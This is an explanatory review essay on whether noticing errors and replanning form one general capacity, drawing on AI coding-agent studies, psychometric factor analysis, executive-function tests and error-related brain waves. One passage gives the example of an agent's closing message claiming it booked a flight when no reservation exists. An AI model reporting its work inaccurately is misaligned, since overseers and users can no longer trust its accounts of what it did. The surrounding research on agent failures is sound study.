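# Is noticing errors and replanning a single general capacity in humans and AI models?

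## What noticing errors and replanning involve, and what would make them one capacity

Noticing an error means recognizing that one's own earlier step was wrong, whether or not anyone else points it out. Replanning means choosing a new course after a plan has failed or proved faulty. Psychologists have studied how people notice their errors since the 1960s, and AI researchers now study both abilities in language models that carry out long tasks alone. The two abilities may be several skills that work in sequence, though in ordinary work one follows the other so closely that they are naturally treated as a single skill. The difference matters in practice for AI because improving one general capacity would raise performance on many kinds of task at once, while separate skills would improve piecemeal.

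In an everyday example from *Cooking breakfast after a brain injury* (Tanguay, Davidson and colleagues, 2014), 22 people with brain injuries and 22 healthy people cooked a simulated breakfast on a touch screen. They had to get five foods ready at the same time, starting with the eggs, which took five and a half minutes, and set a virtual table while the food cooked. One healthy participant thought she had pressed the start button for the eggs and noticed only at the end that she had not. She started them then and kept setting the table while they cooked. The eggs got cooked, but the five foods were not ready together.

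The agent case comes from *Failure as a Process* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026), which annotates 1,794 runs of AI coding agents working in a text terminal. In one run, an agent using the model GPT-5 had to build a website inside a repository, a folder whose history the program git tracks. At step 2, it ran a command to move into that folder. The command failed without printing anything, and the agent assumed it had worked. It then wrote every page in the wrong place. The first error message came at step 23, when git could not store the files because the folder the agent was working in was not a repository.

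A language model takes in text and produces text. The software developer Simon Willison wrote in September 2025 that an agent "runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal". Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* (2026) describes the harness, a program around the model that gives it the task, executes the commands it writes and returns the results. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (Rahman, Kim and colleagues, 2026) divides each step of a run into a thought, an action and an observation. The whole sequence of steps is called the trajectory. Trajectories in that paper average 28 steps on software repair and 33 on terminal tasks, and the longest reach 200. Each action changes the situation for the next one, so an early error can affect later steps. The agent's closing message is also an unreliable account of what happened. In Anthropic's example, an agent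 may write that it has booked a flight when the airline's database holds no reservation.

### The stages of the loop

Both cases follow the same sequence. A person or AI agent acts, compares the result with the goal, notices a mismatch, looks for its cause, corrects it or chooses a new plan, and carries on. The woman at the touch screen registered that the eggs were not cooking, which is error-noticing (many papers say detection). She traced the trouble to a button she had never pressed, which is localization, or identifying which step was wrong. Pressing the button was correction. By then the five foods could not all be ready together, so she replanned on a small scale: she gave up that aim and set the table while she waited. Recovery is getting back on course after an error. In the website run, the comparison had already gone wrong at step 2. Environment feedback, a signal from outside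 the agent, finally exposed the error, and the agent would have had to look back 21 steps to localize it.

In *HCI in Italy*, a paper on designing software around its users' errors, Rizzo, Parlangeli and colleagues (1996) describe a similar sequence in people: a mismatch emerges, the person realizes that their own action produced it, finds the source, and gets past the problem. They add that people often skip some of these phases. Restarting a frozen program, for example, gets rid of the problem without any diagnosis and may be the smoothest way back to work.

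The same paper distinguishes two kinds of error that people notice in different ways. In a slip, the action departs from a sound intention, as with the eggs, while a mistake, in this technical sense, faithfully carries out a wrong intention. Checking the action against the intention can expose a slip but not a mistake, because in a mistake the two agree. To notice a mistake, the person needs further knowledge that makes the result look wrong, and that knowledge has to come to mind at the right moment. So even noticing errors may not be a single capacity.

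Researchers can score the stages separately. *Brain Structures and Cognitive Abilities Important for the Self-Monitoring of Speech Errors* (2020) counted an error in picture naming as detected if the speaker tried to repair it ("cat … I mean dog"), even if the repair was also wrong. In AI research, *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (2026) measures detecting, locating and correcting errors as three abilities. *Latent Failure, Distant Repair* (2026) counts the steps between the one that caused a failure and the one at which the agent first acknowledges it.

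These measurements matter because a model can succeed at one stage and fail at another. *The Self-Correction Illusion* (2026), drawing on earlier experiments by Tyen and colleagues, describes localization as the bottleneck, because models can repair an error when told where it is but cannot reliably find it. Zhao and colleagues saw a version of this in real runs. In 24 percent of the failed runs, the agent detected that something was wrong but kept repairing the wrong cause. Those futile repairs made up 39 percent of all the steps agents took after their runs had become unrecoverable.

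Papers differ most in how they define recovery. Rahman and colleagues count a step as an error only if it commits the agent to something, is wrong on the evidence available at that point, and leads away from any path that could still solve the task. They count the agent as having recovered if it eventually solves the whole task. *ReTerm* (2026) instead requires evidence that the agent fixed the particular error, even if the task then fails for another reason. An agent that fixes one error but fails the task because of a second has therefore recovered under *ReTerm*'s definition but not under Rahman and colleagues'. This means that recovery rates from the two papers are not comparable, and that a correlation between noticing errors and recovering from them will depend on the definition the researcher chose. Solving the whole task also depends on skill at the task, which is one reason an agent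 may notice its error and still not recover.

### Three meanings of "a single capacity"

Each person's or model's scores can be arranged in a grid, with a row for each stage and a column for each task, such as cooking, arithmetic or fixing software. The within-task claim, which concerns the columns, is that those who notice their errors well in a given task also locate and correct them well, and replan well, in that task. The across-task claim, which concerns the rows, is that those who notice errors well in cooking also notice them well in arithmetic, and likewise for every other stage. The one-mechanism claim is that the same process produces all the scores in the grid.

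A skilled cook who is bad at algebra might handle every stage well when cooking and badly when doing algebra. If most people were like that, the within-task claim would hold and the across-task claim would fail. The opposite would be true if proofreaders could spot errors in any text but varied unpredictably in whether they could fix them. Even a single mechanism could produce uneven scores, because it would depend on what the person knows about the task.

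Research on quick decisions shows how ambiguous the one-mechanism claim can be. *Metacognition in human decision-making* (2012) reviews experiments by the psychologist Patrick Rabbitt and his co-workers, who found that people reliably detect and correct their own errors without feedback. They do this less well if the stimulus disappears sooner or the next one follows too closely. Rabbitt compared the process to a committee that acts on the early votes and finds, when the late ones come in, that it chose wrongly. On this account, people notice an error because the original decision process continues after they respond. That is one mechanism in a sense, but it ties noticing to the task at hand and leaves out replanning. It also suggests that people will notice errors best where they already decide well. Vidal, Burle and Hasbroucq (2020), in *Errors and Action Monitoring*, instead interpret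 experiments on fast responses in terms of several specific mechanisms for preventing, detecting, inhibiting and correcting errors, with a change of strategy as the fallback. Both accounts are based on responses that take about a second, which are very different from a task like rebuilding a website.

### What each kind of evidence can show

Correlations across people or models are direct evidence about the within-task and across-task claims, but they are weak evidence for a single mechanism because quite different arrangements of mechanisms can produce the same correlations.

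Dissociations, in which damage impairs one ability and spares another, are better suited to testing the one-mechanism claim because they show that parts can fail separately. *Role of Frontal Functions in Executing Routine Sequential Tasks* (2019) sorts brain-injured patients' errors in everyday routines into five types, including failures of monitoring and checking that lead people to repeat steps or leave a task unfinished. These types don't map neatly onto the brain, since the review links right frontal damage to both monitoring and inhibition and attributes most errors to several impairments. Even a clean dissociation would leave the correlational claims open. A car's brakes and engine can fail separately, but careful owners maintain both, so cars with good brakes will tend to have good engines.

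Training tests more directly whether two tasks share a mechanism, because it can show transfer, which is improvement on tasks outside the training. If practice at finding bugs in code also helped someone find faults in a travel plan, the practice must have changed something that both activities use. That shared element could be as small as a habit of rereading one's work.

In language models, researchers can also look for shared internal signals using a probe, a simple classifier trained on a model's internal activations to detect some property, such as whether the current answer is wrong. If a probe trained on one task or stage worked on another, the two would share a signal. But the model may not use a signal that a probe can detect. In *Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models* (2025), a probe correctly flagged 178 errors and raised 22 false alarms. Prompting the model to reconsider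 the flagged steps fixed at most 11.8 percent of the real errors, or about 21 of the 178.

### Factor analysis and its limits

Researchers usually make sense of many correlations with factor analysis, which the psychologist Charles Spearman developed in the early twentieth century. They use the variation that test scores share to infer unobserved abilities, or factors. Suppose a large group of people takes four tests, and their scores correlate as in this invented table.

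| | Noticing, arithmetic | Noticing, speech | Replanning, route | Replanning, puzzle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noticing, arithmetic | 1 | 0.56 | 0.48 | 0.40 |
| Noticing, speech | 0.56 | 1 | 0.42 | 0.35 |
| Replanning, route | 0.48 | 0.42 | 1 | 0.30 |
| Replanning, puzzle | 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.30 | 1 |

A test's loading is its correlation with the factor. If one factor is all that the tests share, the correlation between any two of them equals the product of their loadings. Loadings of 0.8, 0.7, 0.6 and 0.5 reproduce the table exactly (for example, 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56). We can also calculate the loadings from the correlations. For example, 0.56 × 0.48 / 0.42 = 0.64, which is 0.8 squared. The square of a loading is the share of that test's variation that the factor accounts for, which averages 43.5 percent across the four tests. Every test loads positively, so this is a general factor.

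Different correlations could have ruled out a single factor. Suppose the noticing tests still correlated at 0.56 with each other and the replanning tests at 0.30, but every correlation between a noticing test and a replanning test was 0.10. A single factor requires 0.56 × 0.30 to equal 0.10 × 0.10, but the first product is 0.168 and the second is 0.01. The analyst would then need two factors, one for noticing and one for replanning.

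Scores on human intelligence tests yield a general factor, called *g*, which typically accounts for 40 to 60 percent of the variation, according to Conway, Kovacs and colleagues (2021) in *Individual Differences in Attention and Intelligence*. *Beyond Simple Averaging* (2026) describes a broad consensus that correlations between test scores imply a common source. *A Psychometric Network Analysis of CHC Intelligence Measures* (2023) objects that this view confuses a statistical summary with a brain mechanism that may or may not exist.

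The objection goes back to Godfrey Thomson, who in 1916 proposed that each test draws on a sample of many small mental "bonds", and that tests correlate because their samples overlap. In a simple example, four tests draw on six independent processes, and each pair of tests shares a different process. Each test score is the sum of three processes that contribute equally, so any two tests have a correlation of one third. A single factor with a loading of 0.58 on every test fits these correlations perfectly, even though each process serves only two tests and the factor corresponds to nothing in the test-takers' minds.

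Process overlap theory, which Kovacs and Conway developed, adds psychological detail to Thomson's idea. Some of the processes are specific to verbal, spatial or other material. Others are used in many kinds of tests and belong to executive attention, the control of attention in pursuit of a goal. Conway and colleagues simulated 1,000 people, each with 200 independent processes, 50 of them executive, taking nine tests of 100 items. Each item drew on about 20 processes. Abstract reasoning items used roughly 14 executive and 6 specific processes, while verbal and spatial items used roughly 6 executive and 14 specific. To get an item right, a person had to pass both its executive part and its specific part, so the chances of passing each were multiplied. Someone with a 0.9 chance on one part and 0.5 on the other would succeed 45 percent of the time, and strength in one part could not make up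 for a lack in the other. The standard statistical model with *g* at the top fitted the resulting scores very well over 200 repetitions, although the simulation contained no general ability.

The simulation shows only that this is possible. When the same researchers analyzed three real datasets, their theory fit less well. Inhibition, updating of memory and task-shifting each predicted *g* in the simulation, but only updating did in the real data. They blame tasks that fail to isolate the processes, which may be right, but that explanation also spares their theory. Experiments have not settled the question either. In *Fluid Intelligence Is (Much) More than Working Memory Capacity* (2023), people did worse on a hard reasoning test when a second task occupied their executive processes, but not when it occupied their short-term stores for words or images. The paper says this fits process overlap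 theory neatly, but we would expect the same result if there were a single central controller.

### Correcting for unreliable tests

A low correlation can mislead as easily as a high one. Reliability is how consistently a test ranks the same people or models on repetition, from 0 to 1. Any score mixes a stable part with luck. Luck on one test has nothing to do with luck on the other, so it widens the spread of both sets of scores without adding to what they share, and the observed correlation shrinks. The standard correction reverses this:

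r_true = r_observed / sqrt(rel_1 × rel_2)

Suppose a noticing test with a reliability of 0.5 and a replanning test with a reliability of 0.4 correlate at 0.15. To correct for unreliability, we divide 0.15 by the square root of the product of the reliabilities (√0.20, or about 0.447), which gives a correlation of about 0.34. The shared variation, which is the square of the correlation, rises from about 2 percent to about 11 percent. With tests this unreliable, even two measures of the same ability would correlate at only about 0.45.

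This problem affects research on noticing errors and replanning. Conway and colleagues point out that classic attention tasks rank people poorly because psychologists designed them for experiments. In the Stroop task, for example, people name the ink colour of a word that spells a different colour. Nearly everyone slows down, so the experiment gives a robust result but shows little difference between people.

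The correction for unreliability magnifies uncertainty along with the estimate. With 200 people, an observed correlation of 0.15 has a 95 percent interval of roughly 0.01 to 0.28, and the corrected interval runs from 0.03 to 0.63, even if the reliabilities are known exactly. The correction also assumes that luck on the two tests is unrelated. Using the same agent run to score both noticing and fixing errors breaks that assumption, because one clear error message can raise both scores.

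### Two tiers of control

The model in Tomasello's (2024) *An agency-based model of executive and metacognitive regulation* falls between one mechanism and a loose collection of them. It starts from control systems such as the thermostat, which compares a room's temperature with a target and acts on the difference. In the model, executive processes monitor and control action and attention. Metacognitive processes, one tier higher, monitor and control the executive processes, so thinking and planning can also be checked. Tomasello contrasts this with the common division of executive function into inhibition, working memory and cognitive flexibility, which in his view lumps together a process, a workspace and a trait.

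In this model, the loop of comparing and adjusting occurs twice, once for actions and once for planning. The cook who sees that the eggs are not cooking and presses the button is regulating an action. If she also concludes that trusting her memory of the buttons was a bad way to run the task, and decides to check each food from then on, she is regulating her planning.

Tomasello argues that the executive tier emerges at 9 to 12 months of age and the metacognitive tier at 3 to 4 years. Part of the evidence for the earlier date is that babies start to search reliably for a moved toy at around 11 months. Before then, a baby who has found a toy under one cloth and watches someone hide it under another will often search under the first again. Between one and three, then, children should be able to plan and to hold back a wrong action, but not to reassess a decision in the light of new information.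 They would notice wrong steps at an earlier age than wrong plans, even though both are control of the same general form. The ages do not prove that two mechanisms exist, because a two-year-old may instead have a single control process and lack only the memory and language to apply it to her own plans.

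## Executive function and planning tests: how scores correlate across people

Psychologists usually study mental control with tests of executive function, the processes that direct other mental processes toward a goal. The standard tests call on abilities that noticing errors and replanning both seem to need, such as keeping a goal in mind, holding back a wrong response and switching rules, though they weren't designed to measure either one. If people who did well on one of these tests also did well on the others, a single capacity for handling errors would be more plausible.

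By the late 1990s, researchers had given such tests to students, elderly people, children and people with brain damage. Correlations between scores on different tests were usually 0.40 or lower, and many researchers concluded that executive function was several separate abilities. In *The Unity and Diversity of Executive Functions*, Miyake, Friedman and colleagues (2000) pointed out two other possible reasons for the low correlations. Many of the tests were unreliable, and every test also required skills unrelated to control, which they called the task impurity problem. For example, the Stroop task, which uses mismatched colour words, also requires colour vision, and the team excluded a colour-blind student who struggled with it.

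### Nine tasks and three factors

To address this, they measured each ability with several dissimilar tasks and analyzed only what those tasks had in common. They gave 137 undergraduates at the University of Colorado nine tasks, three for each of three abilities.

Inhibition means holding back an automatic response. Besides the Stroop task, the students did an antisaccade task, in which a square flashed on one side of the screen and then an arrow appeared on the other for 150 milliseconds. Students who glanced at the square were likely to miss the arrow. In the stop-signal task, they sorted words into animals and non-animals as fast as they could, but had to hold back their answer whenever a tone sounded.

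Updating means replacing old information in memory with new. In one task, the students saw 15 words one at a time and then wrote down the last metal, country, relative and so on. In another, they recalled the last four letters of a list without knowing when it would end. In the third, they counted high, medium and low tones separately and pressed a button at the fourth tone of each pitch.

Switching, which the paper calls shifting, means moving between tasks or rules. The simplest task used lists of 30 numbers. The students added 3 to every number on one list, subtracted 3 from every number on another, and alternated between adding and subtracting on the last. Alternating took 15.5 seconds longer on average, and each student's extra time was their score. The other two tasks also measured the time lost in switching. In one, students switched between judging a number and judging a letter. In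 the other, they switched between a large figure and the small shapes that composed it.

The individual scores correlated weakly, at 0.34 or less, but the correlations followed a pattern. This table shows the average correlations within and between the three groups of tasks.

| | Switching tasks | Updating tasks | Inhibition tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switching tasks | 0.29 | 0.16 | 0.09 |
| Updating tasks | 0.16 | 0.25 | 0.14 |
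| Inhibition tasks | 0.09 | 0.14 | 0.19 |

Tasks meant to measure the same ability correlated more strongly with each other than with the other tasks, though for inhibition the difference was small. Miyake and colleagues then used confirmatory factor analysis, in which researchers specify in advance which tasks belong to which factor and check how well that grouping reproduces the correlations. The three factors correlated much more strongly than the tasks did, with correlations of 0.63 between updating and inhibition, 0.56 between updating and switching, and 0.42 between switching and inhibition. A model with three correlated factors fit significantly better than a model with one factor or a model with three unrelated factors. Miyake and colleagues called this result "unity and diversity".

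With 137 students, these estimates are rough. The 95 percent interval for the correlation between updating and inhibition runs from 0.30 to 0.96, so the two could be loosely related or almost the same thing. Merging them into one factor raised the misfit statistic by 4.00, just above the 3.84 needed for significance, so the case for three abilities rather than two was narrow from the start.

### A common factor and two specific ones

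Friedman and Miyake later rearranged the model. Instead of three correlated factors, it has a common factor on which all nine tasks load, plus specific factors for whatever a group of tasks shares beyond that. The specific factors are uncorrelated with the common factor and with each other, so the correlation between two tasks has at most two parts:

same ability: r = (common loading 1 × common loading 2) + (specific loading 1 × specific loading 2)

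different abilities: r = common loading 1 × common loading 2

Suppose every updating and switching task loads at 0.4 on the common factor and at 0.3 on its specific factor. Two updating tasks would then correlate at 0.4² + 0.3² = 0.25, while an updating task and a switching task would correlate at 0.4² = 0.16. Both values are close to the averages in the table.

When researchers fit this model, they need specific factors for updating and switching but not for inhibition. *Genetic and Environmental Associations Between Processing Speed and Executive Functions* (Karhadkar, Friedman and colleagues, 2026) reports that work with the model has found no evidence of variation specific to inhibition, meaning that inhibition tasks share nothing beyond the common factor. Inhibition coincided with the common factor only in work after the original 2000 study. If we treat the three factors from 2000 as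 tests and calculate their loadings on a common factor from their correlations, updating loads at 0.92, inhibition at 0.69 and switching at 0.61.

In this model, the common factor is interpreted as the ability to form goals, keep them active and use them to steer other processing, especially amid distraction. On this view, inhibition has no factor of its own because keeping a goal active is enough to override a habit. Someone who keeps the instruction "name the ink" firmly in mind will not read the word aloud, and needs no separate process to suppress reading. Karhadkar and colleagues describe the switching-specific factor as the ability to replace goals flexibly, and the updating-specific factor as working memory and retrieval from memory.

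If this interpretation is right, error-noticing and replanning would have something in common but remain partly separate. To notice an error, a person has to compare the result with a goal, which they cannot do after losing track of the goal. *The role of prefrontal cortex in cognitive control and executive function* (Friedman and Robbins, 2021) describes the "goal neglect" that John Duncan and his colleagues observed in people with head injuries, who disregarded task requirements they knew perfectly well. Replanning would also need the common factor, along with the ability to let go of a goal or method and adopt another. This is an extrapolation, because none of the nine tasks measures how well people notice their own errors.

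### How well the models hold up

In *The unity and diversity of executive functions*, Karr, Areshenkoff and colleagues (2018) collected factor analyses of executive tests from 46 samples totaling 9,756 people. Most of the individual papers reported that some model fit well. To test how dependable those findings were, Karr and colleagues simulated 5,000 samples from the correlations in 21 of the studies and fitted seven competing models to each sample.

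No model fit consistently. Among adults, the model with a common factor and two specific factors did best, but it met the usual standards of fit in only 41 to 42 percent of cases. It fit clearly better than the other models in 8 to 30 percent, depending on the measure and margin used. Among children and adolescents, a single-factor model did best, with acceptable fit in 32 to 36 percent of cases. Karr and colleagues suspect that journals have favoured models that happened to fit one small sample and might not fit the next. Even a correct model can miss the standards by chance when the sample is small, so the low rates don't prove the models wrong, but they do make a good fit in any one study weak evidence.

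The structure also seems to change with age. Researchers most often accepted models with one or two factors in preschoolers, three in schoolchildren, three or the nested arrangement in adolescents and adults, and two or three in older adults. Zanini, Miranda and colleagues (2021), in *An Adaptable, Open-Access Test Battery to Study the Fractionation of Executive-Functions*, found three correlated factors in 146 people aged 9 to 15, the ages at which they expect the three abilities to become distinguishable. Participants worked at their own pace and answered aloud, so slow button-pressing could not be mistaken for poor control.

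Children may seem to begin with one general ability that later divides partly because of how the studies are designed. Samples often mix children of different ages, and the older ones do better at nearly everything, which by itself raises every correlation and makes a single factor fit better. Studies of different age groups also tend to use different tasks, as Zanini and colleagues point out, and some measure plain memory span instead of updating.

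Twin studies examine why people differ on these factors. Identical twins share all their genes and fraternal twins about half on average, so if identical twins are much more alike on a trait, genes probably influence it. *Individual Differences in Executive Functions* (2012), Miyake and Friedman's own summary of the research, lists substantial genetic contributions and some stability over development among its four main conclusions. Karhadkar and colleagues studied 797 Colorado twins tested at about 17 and again at about 29. They report that earlier work attributed most differences in executive function to genes and a smaller part to experiences that twins do not share, with no detectable effect of growing up in the same home. In *Voir La Vie Sans Rose-Colored Glasses*, Paap and Majoubi (2025) doubt that speaking two languages improves executive function, and they cite its strong heritability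 as a reason why experience has so little effect on it.

A heritable common factor could still consist of many mechanisms. If genes influenced Thomson's overlapping processes, those processes would also produce a heritable factor, because identical twins would resemble each other in hundreds of separate processes and therefore in the factor that summarizes them.

### The dispute over inhibition

If inhibition is one ability, people who resist distraction well in one task should also do so in others. Rabbitt reported in 1997 that his laboratory had found no such consistency across a wide range of Stroop-like tasks. *Bilingual advantages in executive functioning* (Paap and Sawi, 2014) collected more results like this. In one study of 49 people, the six correlations among four versions of the Stroop task fell between −0.13 and 0.22, and none was significant. Among 504 children, the Stroop task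 correlated at 0.14 with a version that used numbers of different sizes. In the flanker task, people report the direction of an arrow surrounded by arrows that may point the other way. In the Simon task, the side of the screen where something appears conflicts with the side of the correct button. Scores on these two tasks correlated at −0.01.

Paap and Sawi also gave four tasks to 120 students and calculated 13 scores. Most of the correlations between scores meant to measure the same ability were not statistically significant, and many were near zero. Monitoring, which in this literature means watching for conflict between possible responses, is one of the few executive abilities obviously connected to noticing errors. Paap and Sawi found that measures of it agreed no better in past research.

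The scoring is partly to blame. A Stroop score is a difference: the average time on conflicting words minus the average time on neutral items. Subtraction removes general speed, as intended, but it also removes most of what distinguishes one person from another and leaves the luck behind. When the two times vary equally across people, the reliability of the difference is

rel_difference = (rel_times − r_times) / (1 − r_times)

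where rel_times is the average reliability of the two times and r_times is the correlation between them. If the times have an excellent reliability of 0.9 but correlate at 0.8, the difference has a reliability of (0.9 − 0.8) / (1 − 0.8), or 0.5. If they correlate at 0.85, it drops to 0.33. *Miyake Revisited*, which validates a freely available version of the battery, attributes the repeated failure to find an inhibition-specific factor to task impurity and to the poor reliability of tasks such as the Stroop and stop-signal tasks.

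*The common factor of executive functions measures nothing but speed* argues that the common factor reflects how fast people take in information. If so, the factor would have no special connection with goals, and even less with errors. The paper also cites research, including work by Hedge and colleagues, Rouder and Haaf, and Rey-Mermet and colleagues, that casts doubt on whether people differ meaningfully in specific executive functions at all, especially inhibition.

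Defenders reply that they use factors precisely because single tasks correlate weakly with one another. Friedman and Robbins argue that extracting what several tasks share removes random error and the incidental demands of each task. Paap and Sawi concede part of this, noting that studies by Nash Unsworth's group found small but significant correlations between inhibition tasks, such as 0.25 to 0.35 in size for antisaccade and flanker scores. The inhibition factor in these studies also correlated at 0.54 on average with a working memory factor. Paap and Sawi still find it unsettling that inhibition seems to unify executive function when no single task measures it well.

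Unreliability cannot be the whole explanation in the data of Miyake and colleagues. Their Stroop and stop-signal scores had reliabilities of 0.72 and 0.92, yet correlated at 0.18. Correcting for unreliability raises this only to 0.22, and the top of the 95 percent interval only to about 0.41. The word-category and letter tasks for updating were far less reliable, at 0.31 and 0.42, but correlated at 0.34, which the correction raises to 0.94. These two tasks may therefore measure nearly the same thing, while the inhibition tasks mostly do not. (The reliabilities come from a single session, so they miss any change in a person from one day to the next.)

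A factor can exist under these conditions, but it captures little of each score. The three inhibition tasks correlated at 0.19 on average, so a factor that they shared equally would account for only about 19 percent of the variation in each. The statistical model therefore cannot show whether an inhibition-specific factor is absent because inhibition is the same thing as goal maintenance, as Friedman and Miyake believe, or because the tasks have too little in common to form a factor of their own.

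Speed is clearly part of what executive tests measure, but its correlations with executive function leave room for something else. Karhadkar and colleagues report that the two looked almost identical in studies that didn't subtract ordinary response times, and were still moderately to strongly correlated in studies that did. In adolescent twins, genetic influences on perceptual speed correlated between 0.19 and 0.63 with those on the common and updating-specific factors.

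### Overlap with fluid intelligence

Fluid intelligence is the ability to solve unfamiliar problems by reasoning, without relying on learned knowledge. Researchers have assigned so many functions to executive control, including planning, problem-solving and decision-making, that the psychologist Timothy Salthouse has questioned whether it differs from fluid intelligence. A person could be good at both noticing errors and replanning simply because they reason well. The two skills would then correlate, but the capacity they share would not be specific to errors.

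Friedman and Robbins conclude that the common factor and general intelligence overlap but are different. Karhadkar and colleagues note that the updating-specific factor predicts intelligence scores beyond what the common factor predicts. This fits the result from Conway and colleagues' real datasets, where only updating predicted *g*. Managing what is in memory thus seems to be the part of executive function most closely related to intelligence. A person or agent in the middle of a long task needs this ability to keep track of what has already been done. Goal switching, which seems closer to replanning, is less closely related to intelligence.

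Conway and colleagues also explain why researchers disagree so much about how to divide up control. Randall Engle's group treats control of attention as one broad ability, an approach that grew out of working memory experiments with ordinary adults. The three-factor approach grew out of research on the frontal lobes and on patients with brain damage, where separating abilities that can fail independently is useful. Each group chose tasks to suit its purpose, and that choice affects how many factors emerge.

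### Planning puzzles and multitasking

Psychologists usually test planning with puzzles. In the Tower of Hanoi, a person rearranges disks of different sizes on three pegs to match a target, moving one disk at a time and never placing a larger disk on a smaller one. The Tower of London is a similar puzzle that uses coloured balls. Miyake and colleagues gave their students two Hanoi problems with four disks, each solvable in 15 moves, and counted the total number of moves. The students averaged 46 moves, compared with the minimum of 30.

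A person can solve the puzzle by planning. To move the largest disk, they first work out how to clear the smaller ones out of the way, then how to move the largest of those, and so on. This guarantees the shortest solution but requires remembering a series of intermediate goals. Most people instead make whichever move brings the disks visibly closer to the target, which is easier but fails when the correct move seems to lead away from the target.

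The students' errors fit this account. In the shortest solutions, 26 percent of moves took a disk away from its final place, but 55 percent of the students' first errors came at such moves. Another type of move, which temporarily blocked the target peg, made up 33 percent of the solutions, and 68 percent of first errors came at those moves. (Some moves did both.) Of the three factors, inhibition best predicted the score, with a coefficient of 0.37, while switching and updating did not significantly improve the prediction. Miyake and colleagues concluded that the Tower of Hanoi, as psychologists usually give it, should not count as a test of planning. They cited research suggesting that the same may be true of the Tower of London.

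Other tests try to imitate the demands of everyday life. In the common version of the Six Elements Test, a person has ten minutes for six simple jobs, which are two sets each of dictation, sums and picture naming. The person doesn't have time to finish them all, but must do part of every set and may not do two sets of the same kind in a row. The hard part is remembering to switch jobs without a cue. The test is best known for patients who fail it after passing ordinary executive tests. Tanguay and colleagues' participants faced similar demands when they cooked five foods at once while setting a table.

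Miyake and colleagues included a simpler test of doing two things at once. The students traced mazes for three minutes, listed words beginning with given letters for three minutes, and then did both together. The score was how much worse they did on the combined task. None of the three factors predicted it. Coordinating several tasks may therefore be another separate ability, although Miyake and colleagues warn against reading much into a null result. Friedman and Robbins report that the other candidate abilities of this sort that researchers have tested correlated with the usual three but remained partly separate.

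### Card sorting and changes of plan

In the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test, a person matches cards to one of four reference cards by colour, number or shape, and has to work out the right rule from feedback. In the version that Miyake and colleagues used, the word RIGHT or WRONG appeared after each card, and the rule changed after eight correct matches in a row. The students knew that the rule would change, but not exactly when. The main score was the number of perseverative errors, in which a person keeps following the old rule after it has stopped working. Students averaged 32 of these errors, with a range of 15 to 67.

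Switching ability predicted this score with a coefficient of 0.38, and adding inhibition did not significantly improve the prediction. This supports the traditional view that the test measures the ability to change approach. But switching accounts for only about a seventh of the variation (0.38² ≈ 0.14). People can also perseverate because they fail to keep the current rule in verbal memory.

In this sample, scores on card sorting, the Tower of Hanoi and the two-tasks test did not correlate the way we would expect if planning and replanning formed one general ability. Card sorting correlated at −0.02 with the tower and 0.06 with the two-tasks test. The tower and the two-tasks test correlated at −0.18, meaning that people who solved the puzzles in fewer moves did slightly worse at combining tasks.

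These figures show no shared planning factor that fluid intelligence could explain. The study had no intelligence test, but operation span, in which people check sums while memorizing words, predicts fluid intelligence and can serve as a rough stand-in. It correlated at 0.04 with the tower and 0.16 with card sorting, and controlling for it changes the correlation between those two only from −0.02 to −0.03. A battery of several tower puzzles might well yield a factor, but it could reflect only skill at tower puzzles. *Advancing understanding of executive function impairments and psychopathology* criticizes treating planning as a separate ability and argues that planning tasks draw on a common set of simpler processes. That could be true even though the tests do not correlate, because each may draw on those processes in different proportions. If card sorting depends on switching and the tower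 on inhibition, the coefficients above imply a correlation of only about 0.38 × 0.42 × 0.37, or 0.06.

Of the 14 tests in the study, only card sorting systematically makes people abandon an approach because it has failed. In the switching tasks, an instruction or on-screen cue determines every change. The stop-signal task requires people to cancel a response but not replace it. In the tone-counting task, if a student pressed the button at the wrong time, the program reset the count for that pitch to zero, so that a momentary lapse would do less damage. This makes sense for measuring updating, but it also keeps an early error from affecting everything after it.

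The average student used 16 more moves than necessary in the Tower of Hanoi, and so must have made errors and recovered from them. But the total number of moves does not distinguish a person who planned badly and recovered quickly from one who planned well and then spent ten moves undoing a single slip. Miyake and colleagues analyzed only each student's first error on each problem, because after that the students faced different positions and were hard to compare.

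Card sorting separates noticing errors from replanning somewhat better. People are told WRONG when they make an error, so their scores mainly reflect how well they then work out whether the rule has changed and find a new one. The near-zero correlation with the tower test therefore suggests that skill at finding a new rule after external feedback is a poor predictor of how efficiently someone solves a puzzle in which they must find their own errors. With about 134 students, the 95 percent interval for that correlation runs from −0.19 to 0.15. Even if both tests had a reliability of only 0.5, correcting for it would raise the upper end to no more than about 0.30.

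## Noticing one's own mistakes: how scores correlate across people

Executive function tests rarely capture the moment a person notices their own error. Three other measures come closer: a brain wave that follows a mistaken response, the slowing of the next response, and how well people's confidence separates their right answers from their wrong ones. Researchers have compared all three across tasks to see whether people who catch their errors in one task also catch them in another.

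### A brain wave that follows errors

The error-related negativity (ERN) is a dip in voltage at the scalp within about a tenth of a second after a mistaken response. Researchers record it with a cap of electrodes while a person does a fast, simple task hundreds of times. Suzuki, Novak and colleagues (2021), in *The hierarchical structure of error-related negativities elicited from affective and social stimuli*, used 300 trials of the flanker task. The program flashed a row of arrows for a fifth of a second and adjusted that time to keep accuracy between 75 and 90 percent, so that everyone made some errors. Because the dip is too small to see reliably after a single response, the researchers averaged the voltage from 10 to 110 milliseconds after each response, separately for errors and correct responses, and subtracted one average from the other.

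*Performance monitoring and the medial prefrontal cortex* lists ERNs after errors made with the hand, foot, voice and eyes, and in people who only watched someone else make an error. Differences between people in the ERN are also fairly consistent. Suzuki and colleagues cite reliabilities of about 0.80 within a session and 0.70 between sessions two weeks or two years apart.

*The ERN is the ERN is the ERN?* (Riesel, Weinberg and colleagues, 2013) compared the ERN in the flanker task, the Stroop task and a go/no-go task, where people press a button for most stimuli but must hold back for some. People's ERN amplitudes correlated between 0.64 and 0.76 across the tasks, whereas no two of Miyake and colleagues' nine executive tasks correlated above 0.34. If the ERN has a reliability of 0.80 in every task, correcting for unreliability raises the correlations between ERN amplitudes to between 0.80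 and 0.95, which would make the ERN nearly the same trait in all three tasks.

Part of that agreement may arise because some people produce larger brain waves of every kind, not just after errors, for example because their skulls are thinner. Subtracting the wave for correct responses from the wave for errors should remove most of this effect. In *Convergent Validity of ERN and Pe Across Flanker and Go/No-Go Tasks* (Slate, Schroder and colleagues, 2017), this subtraction lowered the correlation between the two tasks from 0.66 to 0.51.

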